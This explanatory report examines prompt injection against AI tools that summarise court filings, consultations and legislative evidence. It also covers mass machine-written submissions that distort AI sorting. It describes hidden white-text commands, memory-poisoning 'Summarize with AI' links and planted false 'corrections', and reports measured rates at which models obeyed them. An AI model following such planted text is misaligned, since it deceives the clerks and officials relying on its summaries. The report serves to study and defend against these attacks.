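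Businesses have used a similar tactic on their own customers. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) described companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already typed in, which asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They traced the practice to free software promoted as a marketing aid, and all the companies involved were real businesses rather than criminal groups.

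The report gives no success rate. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours in Copilot. These figures count attempts and do not cover documents with hidden text.

The buttons still pose a risk to legislatures because their instructions arrive as if the user had typed them, so a tool trained to ignore instructions in documents may follow them anyway. If the assistant saves the instruction, an aide who clicks one button on a trade association's website could get biased answers weeks later, on a different bill.

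### Attempts in the courts

Courts are the closest parallel to a committee, because they must accept documents from people who want to influence them. The cases of hidden instructions in court filings come mainly from Brazil. In São Paulo, a petition filed in 2025 in a suit against a bank contained white text telling any AI agent to grant the claimant's requests. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the court noticed the text only in May 2026. The lawyer's firm said it was investigating how the text got there.

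That same month a labour court in the state of Pará fined two lawyers R$84,200, about $16,000. They had hidden a sentence telling an AI system to contest their client's claim superficially and not to challenge the supporting documents. The likely target was the opposing lawyers' chatbot, since the other side would be the one contesting the claim. The lawyers said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. Their client won part of the claim because the defendant never responded to it, according to an article from the Mato Grosso bar association, OAB-MT.

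The Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May and by November had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). The Supreme Federal Court dealt with its first case in September. The lawyer admitted the attempt and blamed "anguish", while Justice Cristiano Zanin denied that he uses AI for his votes (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). On 1 October, Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reported that a lawyer had been fined R$5,000 for hiding commands in a petition to the court.

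In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut civil suit filed a motion with hidden text instructing any AI model to agree with him. He kept hiding messages after the judge warned him, and said at the hearing that he had been auditing whether the court read his filings. The judge could find no earlier US decision on such conduct. He revoked the man's right to file electronically, so the man must submit all later documents on paper.

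Software helped find some of these texts, and people noticed others themselves. AI tools helped in São Paulo and in Pará, where the court's own system flagged the sentence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that the Supreme Federal Court's technology staff had built a tool to detect such texts. In another Minas Gerais case, the bank's lawyers found a command on all 20 pages of their opponent's appeal and told the judge, who fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100. The Connecticut judge noticed odd stretches of blank space while reading the file on paper.

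All of these are confirmed attempts, but the reports do not identify a ruling that changed because an AI tool followed the hidden instructions. They probably overstate how often the technique fails, since instructions that go unnoticed are not reported. Brazil's National Council of Justice no longer regards the cases as isolated. In a July note, it welcomed a proposal to manage prompt injection as a continuing risk (CNJ, 2026).

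### How often it works

When the preprints came to light, the journal Nature said it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on hidden prompts, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Some evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues, cited by Lin, in which injected text raised the scores in AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. The literature review in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes later experiments in which carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed a review's tone or disrupted it altogether.

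In Lin's own test, however, hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for negative or critical comments. This suggests that their effect depends a good deal on what the user asks for. A clerk who asks for the main arguments in four hundred submissions is probably more likely to get a summary altered by a hidden prompt than one who asks for the weaknesses in each.

Watson and colleagues published the most detailed numbers in November 2026. They tested compliance documents, which companies use to show that products and shipments meet the rules. The six tasks included classifying chemical hazards from a supplier's safety sheet, extracting terms from a vendor's bid and preparing customs records. For each task, they made five artificial source documents. They either hid an instruction at a random place in the document or added it at the end of the prompt, then gave the result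 to five models.

Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Instructions hidden in the document, the method closest to a committee submission, succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions at the end of the prompt. The differences between models were much larger. Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) followed between 84% and 90% of the instructions, while GPT-4o followed 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 10.7%. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Claude by the goal of the instructions, with both delivery methods combined.

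| Aim of the planted text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model do something other than its task | 30% | 0% |
| Make it leave out required information | about 63% (calculated from the other figures) | 5% |
| Make it break the required format | 46% | 1% |
| Make it reveal information it should withhold | 40% | 2% |
| Make it replace a true statement with a false one | 100% | 45% |

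The last row matters most for a legislature. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it looks like ordinary use. The planted text says that a figure is wrong and needs changing, and real users make such requests all the time. A lobbyist seeking a small bias would want this kind of change. A "correction" to the number of farms affected by a pesticide ban would look far less suspicious than an order to ignore the clerk.

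The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The paper describes three wordings of each instruction, which would give 4,500 attempts, but it reports 3,000, which would fit two wordings. It calls its Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. A program counted successes by searching each answer for telltale text, and it could count an answer that quotes the planted text in order to reject it, which might inflate Claude's 45%. In one case, though, Claude leaked a confidential reference number by repeating it in a warning about the suspicious passage that contained it.

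A compliance form also differs from a committee's summary of evidence because it takes its facts from one or two documents, while the summary draws on hundreds, many of them from opponents of whoever planted the sentence. Those other submissions should dilute a false claim about what witnesses think, but they offer little protection against a false technical figure that only one submission supplies.

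### What is known about legislatures

No confirmed case of prompt injection in a document sent to a parliament appears to be public. This is less certain for government consultations and regulators' dockets, because they hold far more files and receive less press attention.

In October 2024 Lord Clement-Jones asked UK ministers how they had assessed the risk of prompt injection in material from outside government that generative AI processes, and whether they had detected any attacks (Willison, 2024). Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied two weeks later that the government had assessed the risk as part of its Generative AI Framework, published that January, and reviews it continually (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2024). He did not say whether the government had detected any attacks or was looking for them. The question covered only the government's tools, so even a full answer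 would have left out Parliament's.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The House of Commons keeps no record of how people use Copilot Chat, and the Lords evidence tool is still a proof of concept. The Superior Court of Justice found its 40 filings after opening an inquiry, and Lin found his 18 papers by typing likely phrases into a search engine. Anyone could search published committee evidence as Lin did, but they would find only wording they could guess.

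Brazil's Chamber of Deputies might be a sensible place to start looking for hidden instructions. Its AI system, Ulysses, already summarises bills and their amendments. Brazilian lawyers have clearly learned to hide instructions in documents, but it is not known whether lobbyists there have too.

### Are newer models and careful staff enough?

A sceptic could reply that current models mostly ignore crude instructions and that staff read the originals anyway. Evidence supports the claim about models. Claude obeyed none of the plain attempts to replace its task, and in one procurement document it noted an embedded instruction to change a price, said it had ignored it and gave the correct total. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that in informal tests by some lawyers, some models quickly spotted the trick and pointed it out, but others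 did not.

But attackers can be subtler, and the falsification results show that subtler attacks are much harder to resist. Legislatures and governments also don't always run the newest model. Parlex runs on GPT-4o, which accepted every falsification in the study by Watson and colleagues. Parlex's closed sources protect it, but GPT-4o would lack that protection if it were used to read committee evidence.

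Even a low success rate can add up over a large inquiry. Imagine a tool that resists 95% of attempts and an inquiry in which 20 organisations each plant a differently worded instruction. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Twenty copies of one instruction would add much less risk, because a model that ignores the first will probably ignore the rest. It is also pessimistic to assume that twenty dishonest organisations would take part in one inquiry.

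Reading the original documents is a limited safeguard. A clerk who opens the association's PDF sees only white space where the instructions are hidden, and the São Paulo petition sat in a court's files for months before anyone noticed its hidden text. A careful reader can catch a summary that misstates a particular submission. But to disprove a false claim about "most witnesses", the clerk would have to read and count all four hundred submissions.

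The CIJMG note relies heavily on human review. It tells judges that reading everything the AI writes critically will neutralise an injection that gets past the filters. That may be reasonable advice for a judge, who has one case file and two parties, each with a lawyer looking for faults in the other's documents. But a committee clerk has hundreds of parties and no opposing counsel to check what they send. Rival groups may check the evidence once it is published, but the members could have read the summary by then.

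## One response steering an AI summary of public input

People often answer public consultations by typing plain text into a web form. A prompt injection in such an answer can work in full view, without white text or hidden layers, if no official reads the answer before the AI tool processes it. How much one answer can change the summary depends on how the tool combines it with the others.

### How Consult sorts a consultation

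The UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) built a tool called Consult to help government departments analyse consultation responses. A committee with thousands of submissions has much the same work to do. DSIT's official May 2025 record of the tool describes a chain of separate prompts to GPT-4o.

Suppose the pesticide inquiry used an online form to ask the public whether a ban should start within two years. Consult would first add background from the consultation document to the question, to give the model details of what the ban covers. The model would then label each answer as agreeing or disagreeing, group the answers into batches by label, and list the themes in each batch, such as crop losses or harm to bees. Further prompts would merge the lists, remove duplicates and reword the themes neutrally, so that "the ban is too fast" might become "length of the transition period". Finally,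 the model would return to the answers, match each one to its themes and give a reason. Officials would see the counts on a dashboard.

Before Consult matches answers to themes, officials who know the policy can merge, split, rename or add themes as they review the list. After the matching, officials can correct the themes that Consult gave to individual answers. They also write the final report, so Consult mostly contributes counts and rankings.

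### The first live use, in Scotland

The Scottish Government, not the Scottish Parliament, was the first to use Consult on a live consultation. Its official account of the results, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, calls this a pilot. The UK government's press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* and the BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* also name the Scottish Government as the user. The Parliament's role comes later, because the consultation was due to inform a bill.

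The consultation drew 2,207 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. Four officials helped refine the themes, and six checked the matching. Someone on the policy team read every response.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, compared the themes Consult gave each response with the themes it had after an official's corrections. The officials changed nothing in 60% of cases. The evaluation also uses the F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches. For one response, let P be the share of Consult's themes that the official kept, and R the share of the official's final themes that Consult had found. Then

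F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If Consult finds one theme and the official adds a second, precision is 1, recall is ½ and the F1 score is ⅔. The average F1 score was 0.76. People also disagree a good deal when they do this task. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 when compared with each other, and they chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

The Scottish figures probably overstate Consult's accuracy slightly. The officials started from Consult's themes instead of a blank form and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted doubtful matches. DSIT reports an earlier test in which a senior adviser decided on the correct themes for a set of responses. Consult agreed with the adviser 62% of the time, and two human labellers did so 70% to 73% of the time.

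Policy officials usually care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts. Makinson and colleagues found that themes moved by about one place or less on average after the corrections, although on two questions one theme moved five places. On the second question, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 responses and another second with 277. After the officials' corrections, the first theme had 250 and the second had 329, which reversed their order. The UK government called the results "nearly identical", which is fair for the list as a whole, but a minister who asked only for the public's main concern would have received a different answer from Consult than from the officials.

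Consult was weakest at identifying points that its list of themes didn't cover. It labelled such points "Other" 47 times, while the officials used that label 793 times. Some of the officials' "Other" labels were mistakes, and some only recorded a negative view. When the officials looked again, they often found that Consult's original list had covered the point before they shortened it.

These evaluations measured accuracy, and neither describes a test with responses written to manipulate the tool. DSIT's list of risks includes model bias and unfamiliar specialist terms, but not respondents who try to steer the results. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 members of the public discussed Consult in small groups. More than 75% were still concerned about "model manipulation" after hearing how i.AI planned to address it, and one said it sounded like something the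 developers "haven't got to grips with". i.AI accepted Nesta's recommendation to develop stronger protection.

### One planted opinion in a small group

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) measured how much a single manipulative participant can influence a consensus statement, a short text in which an LLM sums up a group's shared view. The opinions came from a 2023 UK study in which groups of about five people wrote their views on policy questions. Gudiño-Rosero kept 301 questions beginning with "Should", such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and used 62 of them for the attacks.

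He copied each prompt, which held three to six opinions, and replaced one opinion in the copy with an injected text. There were 80 versions of this text, some for the policy and others against it, in five styles: direct orders, claims that agreement is impossible, emotional appeals, false authority and misleading statistics. Seven models, all small by current standards, then wrote statements with and without the injected text: Llama 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano.

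A text classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. Gudiño-Rosero kept only the pairs in which the statement written without an attack matched the majority view of the group, which left 35,521 pairs. His main measure, the misalignment rate, is the share of pairs in which the injected text changed the label. If N is the number of pairs, and n(A), n(D) and n(U) are the numbers that stayed in agreement, stayed in disagreement and stayed ambiguous, then

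misalignment rate = 1 − [n(A) + n(D) + n(U)] / N.

Any change counts, including one the attacker did not want.

The summary was easiest to steer when a group had no clear majority. Texts in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had disagreed. Texts against a policy were less effective but followed the same pattern, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. Gudiño-Rosero attributes this to the model having less clear guidance from the input when opinions are finely balanced. This is a problem for legislatures because lobbyists have the most to gain from influencing questions on which the public is divided.

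Direct orders and claims that agreement is impossible changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority or misleading statistics did. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models' main weakness is confusing a participant's text with instructions, and that persuasion matters less. However, the comparison does not isolate persuasion, because most of the emotional and statistical texts also specify what the consensus should be. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a passionate submission that only argues for a position.

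The attacks also had unequal political effects. Gudiño-Rosero used GPT-4.1 Mini to infer each party's position on the questions from its 2024 manifesto. In nearly all the models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, produced higher misalignment rates than attacks that suited a group of left-wing parties, most of them pro-independence, such as the Scottish National Party. The cause is unclear because the two groups take positions on different sets of questions, so the gap could come from the questions as well as from a political leaning in the models. Either way, a parliament would have trouble defending a tool that one side can manipulate more easily than the other.

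### A defence in three layers

Gudiño-Rosero used the 239 questions he had set aside to build a three-layer defence for one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B. First, a detector replaces any opinion that looks like an injection with the words "Opinion Deleted". Second, other models reduce each remaining opinion to a label and a few bullet points of reasons, so the model that writes the statement never receives the original wording. Third, the writing model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs developers want, to list each participant's position, work out the majority and only then write the statement.

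| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and rewritten opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, rewritten opinions and training to count | 20.2% |
| As above, but with a calculator tool instead of the training | 29.6% |
| Two other published defences (Defensive Tokens and SecAlign++) | 46–47% |

More than half of the improvement came from teaching the model to count. The calculator result may be more useful to a legislature, because an office that uses a commercial model often cannot retrain it but could have it tally the positions before it writes the summary.

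Even with no attack present, the full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements compared with the ordinary model. When the defended model was attacked, between 27% and 29% of statements that had originally expressed disagreement became ambiguous, which could hide a group's clear opposition.

The detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell only about ten percentage points from 57.9%. Models following the injected text can therefore explain only part of the original rate.

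Much of the rest probably comes from the model's own unreliability. Without any attack, 63% of Llama's statements missed the majority view, and Gudiño-Rosero removed those cases before measuring. A model that is right only about a third of the time will sometimes go wrong when its prompt changes, whatever the new text contains. Replacing an opinion also removes a real one, which can turn a three-to-two majority into a tie. Gudiño-Rosero corrected for the lost opinion when he tested the defence, but that correction does not address the model's unreliability. A comparison with harmless replacement texts would show how much of the misalignment the attacks caused.

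The complete reversals are stronger evidence of steering, because chance errors would be unlikely to turn 58% of disagreeing statements into agreement just when the planted text was meant to produce agreement.

The defence looks less promising in an earlier version of the experiment. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, a preprint they revised in February 2026. They placed each group on a scale from −1 (everyone disagrees with the policy) to +1 (everyone agrees). The defence worked well for groups with a clear majority, but it often pushed evenly divided groups to one side. For groups near −0.5, it changed more than half of the results even when there was no attack. The thesis, which defines the majority differently, found that more than 75% of ambiguous statements kept their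 position under attack. The two versions are hard to compare, but an average loss of 15% could clearly hide a much higher one for some groups.

The test of the defence was also easy. Gudiño-Rosero wrote 40 basic texts, eight in each style, and used half for training and half for testing, so the test attacks closely resembled those in the training data. He warns that adaptive attackers could study a published detector and write texts that get past it.

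### From five opinions to two thousand

The attacker in the experiment supplied one of three to six opinions, whereas one respondent to the Scottish consultation supplied one of 2,207 responses, or about 0.05%. If a planted response affected only the themes assigned to it, it would change each theme's count by at most one. In Consult's count for the second question, the two leading themes were 41 responses apart.

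A single response could matter more if it influenced Consult's list of themes, because every later count depends on that list. Consult puts many responses into one prompt to produce it. Officials check the list, but they would probably notice a strange theme more easily than a missing one. They judged each theme from a few sample responses, three at first and later ten, and a missing theme has no samples. Consult's longer first list might help them, but only if it included the theme. Matching responses to themes would seldom reveal the gap, since Consult rarely used the label "Other". This weakness is inferred from the tool's design, not measured.

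The experiment more closely resembles small consultations. A committee might receive only six submissions on a technical bill, and an aide might paste them all into a chatbot and ask what the witnesses agree on. One planted submission would then have about the same weight as in Gudiño-Rosero's groups, and nobody would have reviewed a list of themes first.

A test from Spain shows that sorting tasks are not inherently safe. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) describes a mock assistant built to process applications for municipal aid. It summarises each applicant's file, checks it against the rules and decides where to send it. That last step resembles assigning a response to a theme. The test used four lightweight models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral, all newer than GPT-4o.

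Without a defence, planted texts sent the file to the wrong place in 38% of attempts. A simple filter that screened the applicant's text before the model read it cut this to 2%. Planted texts also put false statements into summaries in 8% of attempts, with or without the filter. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the filter catches commands, which look out of place among an applicant's details, but not plausible false figures. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because each rate comes from 100 attempts and the AI judge that scored them tended to overcount false summaries.

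Across all the attacks and defences, instructions in visible free-text fields succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those in hidden text and file properties. A consultation team that checked only for hidden text would therefore miss the more effective kind. The team would also have to choose its defence carefully, because another defence, which inserts markers throughout the applicant's text to show that it is untrusted, reduced the share of honest files handled correctly from 80.5% to 59%. The filter left that share unchanged.

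Success rates also depend on the model. In the Spanish test, overall rates ranged from 1.9% for the most resistant model to 15.1% for the least resistant. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Gudiño-Rosero's defence tests, was far easier to manipulate than Claude Sonnet in the compliance tests of Watson and colleagues. The rates in the thesis therefore probably overstate the danger for a parliament that uses a leading model. Consult ran on GPT-4o in May 2025, and i.AI told Nesta that it was testing alternatives.

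In Scotland, a person would also have read any planted instruction, but that safeguard may not last. The UK government said in its press release that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. The Scottish officials also hoped to stop checking everything. If officials read a random 10% of responses, they have a 90% chance of missing any particular one.

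A sample could still expose an attack that had disturbed the sorting of many other responses, but ordinary disagreement would make this difficult. The Scottish officials changed Consult's themes for 40% of responses in a consultation where nobody has reported any manipulation. In a random sample of 200 responses, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. If an attack raised the share needing correction from 40% to 45%, the officials could easily put the difference down to chance. Errors that all favoured one side would look more suspicious, but they also occur without an attack. On the second question, 84 of the 148 themes that the officials removed were the same theme.

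## Mass and false submissions that distort AI sorting of public input

A campaign can also distort an AI tool's counts without planting any instructions, by sending many responses that the tool sorts correctly. A spot check of the sorting would not reveal the problem, because it would not check who wrote the responses.

### How varied letters change a count

Campaigns have long given their supporters a standard letter to sign. Staff who recognise the letter can report 600 copies of it as a single campaign, separately from everyone else's responses. Software can recognise copies by comparing their wording. One common measure takes the sets of short phrases in two letters, A and B, and divides the number of phrases they share by the number that appear in either:

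J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two identical letters get a similarity score of 1, and changing the greeting lowers it only slightly. But letters that make the same argument in different words can score close to 0, and an LLM can write hundreds of them for very little money.

Suppose the pesticide inquiry receives 1,000 individual responses to its online form. Of these, 500 are mainly about harm to bees, 300 say the ban is too fast, and 200 make other points. The trade association then adds 600 letters saying the ban is too fast. The table shows what happens if the tool counts each group of recognised copies as one response.

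| Letters the tool recognises as copies | Total counted | "The ban is too fast" | "Harm to bees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 1,001 | 301 (30%) | 500 (50%) |
| 400 of 600 | 1,201 | 501 (42%) | 500 (42%) |
| None | 1,600 | 900 (56%) | 500 (31%) |

If the tool misses m letters that raise a theme, the theme's share of responses rises from a/N to (a + m)/(N + m), where N is the number of individual respondents and a is the number of them who raised it. The association's theme ranks first even if the tool catches two-thirds of the letters.

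Comparing embeddings instead of wording does not fully solve this, because letters from 600 farmers who independently think the ban is too fast would also have similar embeddings. The text alone often cannot show whether a cluster is one campaign or a widely held opinion, so a tool that collapsed every cluster would erase widely held opinions along with campaigns.

Letters can vary in their arguments as well as their wording. If some of the 600 letters mention crop losses and others mention food prices or rural jobs, the tool may list each as a separate theme. The summary would then describe broad opposition with many independent causes. These effects follow from how sorting tools work, and the numbers are invented.

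### From stolen names to machine-written letters

Mass submissions under false names predate LLMs. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). A broadband industry campaign also produced about half a million fake letters to Congress.

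The industry's campaign accounted for about 8.5 million of the comments. Another 7.7 million or so apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. One advertising company working for the industry's side copied the details of some 1.4 million people from a stolen database. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs.

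Two experiments then tested what language models could add. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, described the first in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past comments about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In October 2019 he submitted 1,001 comments it had generated to a federal consultation on Idaho's programme. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. When he asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. He then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

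In the second experiment, in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails on six policy issues to some 7,100 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. They reported in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) that legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with a gap of less than two percentage points. A reply shows that an office treated an email as worth answering, but it does not show that the email changed a vote.

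Some recipients were angry. A column in The Inter-Mountain (2023), a West Virginia newspaper, called them "victims" and pointed out that many state legislators handle constituents' problems with little or no staff.

### The Southern California air-quality case

The best-known recent case involves an air pollution regulator rather than a legislature. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the board voted to consider more alternatives, which sent the proposal back to a committee.

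Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Its board's agenda items usually draw fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters instead of repetitive form letters. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not say who paid for the campaign.

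CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region. Klink said the campaign had told residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to write. By their account, the 20,000 emails came from real people who agreed to send them.

To check the emails, the district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* gives the number as "roughly 175". Of the five people who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said this was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

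The district had good reason to be cautious. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false emails would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, since people who discover a forgery may be more eager to reply than people who remember clicking a button to send the email.

Several emails also came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. These oddities suggest careless automation, which could have happened without AI. Clevinger later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group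 that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink, a consultant with an interest in attracting clients, claimed in a sponsored article that the platform had made the difference. Many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026). However, Klink also counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The result was 7–5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie, and even a modest influence could have been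 enough to change the outcome.

In a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign used a platform called Speak4 to email the regional air regulator's board, and at least ten of the emails carried the names of people who had not agreed to send them, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails from a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. California lawmakers asked the state's Attorney General to investigate the air-quality campaigns in March 2026, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month.

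### California's response, SB 1159

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) states that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under several California laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume is reasonably consistent with what one person would ordinarily send. The text also prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency.

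That prohibition applies only to AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it would not cover the air-quality campaign, even if every disputed name was false. It also may not cover messages sent to legislators. SB 1159 amends the law on requesting the legislature's records, but the section on false representation refers to a "governmental agency" without defining the term.

Agencies may use "disclosure verification" tools to look for AI content. However, *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the tools that state law requires AI companies to supply as covering audio, images and video. They would not cover the text of an email. The committee also observed that no agency currently treats AI systems as people, which made the effect of the bill's first part hard to predict.

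The analysis quotes a coalition of local governments that treated an uncertain case as settled. The coalition wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people contacted had denied signing them, but only three are known to have done so. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, arguing that officials would have no clear way to tell which comments came from a machine and might have to question people who are entitled to comment under an alias.

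### False submissions to legislatures

The closest confirmed case in a legislature comes from Washington State. People there can register "pro" or "con" on a bill through the legislature's online form, and both parties quote the totals. In February 2026, more than 100,000 people appeared to have signed in against a proposed income tax on millionaires. One of the names was that of State Senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor of the bill, who had not signed in against it. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that a group supporting the tax had confirmed more than 100 false entries and counted 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing.

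April Berg, chair of the House Finance Committee, told the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. In her statement, Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), she referred to "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries and said that the chamber's Chief Clerk was investigating. Nearly 200 people had complained before staff looked, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, and staff found the duplicates with an ordinary text search. That method would have missed false entries that each used a different real name.

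Opponents of the tax replied that the bill was still extremely unpopular. The Senate's Republican leader, John Braun, had said earlier in the month that duplicates made up a small percentage and appeared on both sides. Removing 22,251 entries from 100,000 would leave almost 78,000, but nobody knows how many of those were false.

Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, writes that the campaign "appears" to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The other accounts do not establish that AI was involved. The Washington campaign is a confirmed case of false attribution in a legislature, but not of manipulating an AI system, because the form produced a simple tally and there was no AI tool to mislead.

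Legislators' mail has the same problem. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Texas lawmakers received more than 17,000 letters supporting private school subsidies in 2017 and struggled to find constituents who remembered signing one. The group behind the letters insisted they were genuine. In 2025, Idaho legislators received emails calling for the repeal of the grocery tax, signed with the names of constituents who said they had never sent them. The group involved disputed this and said it had mobilised real people through mailers, texts and calls. Finney (2025), who covered the story for Idaho Reports, does not mention AI. The campaign may have backfired, as Senator Camille Blaylock, who supported repeal, wrote that the emails gave her pause about backing it that year.

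The Idaho legislators discovered the false emails because they knew some of the supposed senders. One legislator's wife spoke to a supposed sender he knew through church, another legislator asked a neighbour, and Representative Rod Furniss found an email sent in his own name. An AI tool that sorted the same inbox by topic and position would have reported strong support for repeal. No public report describes large numbers of false letters misleading a tool that sorts constituent mail. However, some congressional offices already use chatbots for that mail, and few would notice if false letters skewed the results.

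### Should volume matter at all?

One response to mass submissions is to weigh comments by their arguments and evidence instead of counting them as votes. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number of responses is weak evidence of what the public thinks. A US agency must give a reasoned basis for its rules, and a single comment with new evidence should count for more than ten thousand that repeat a slogan. If officials read for arguments, sending many paraphrases of the same letter gains nothing, because they all make the same argument.

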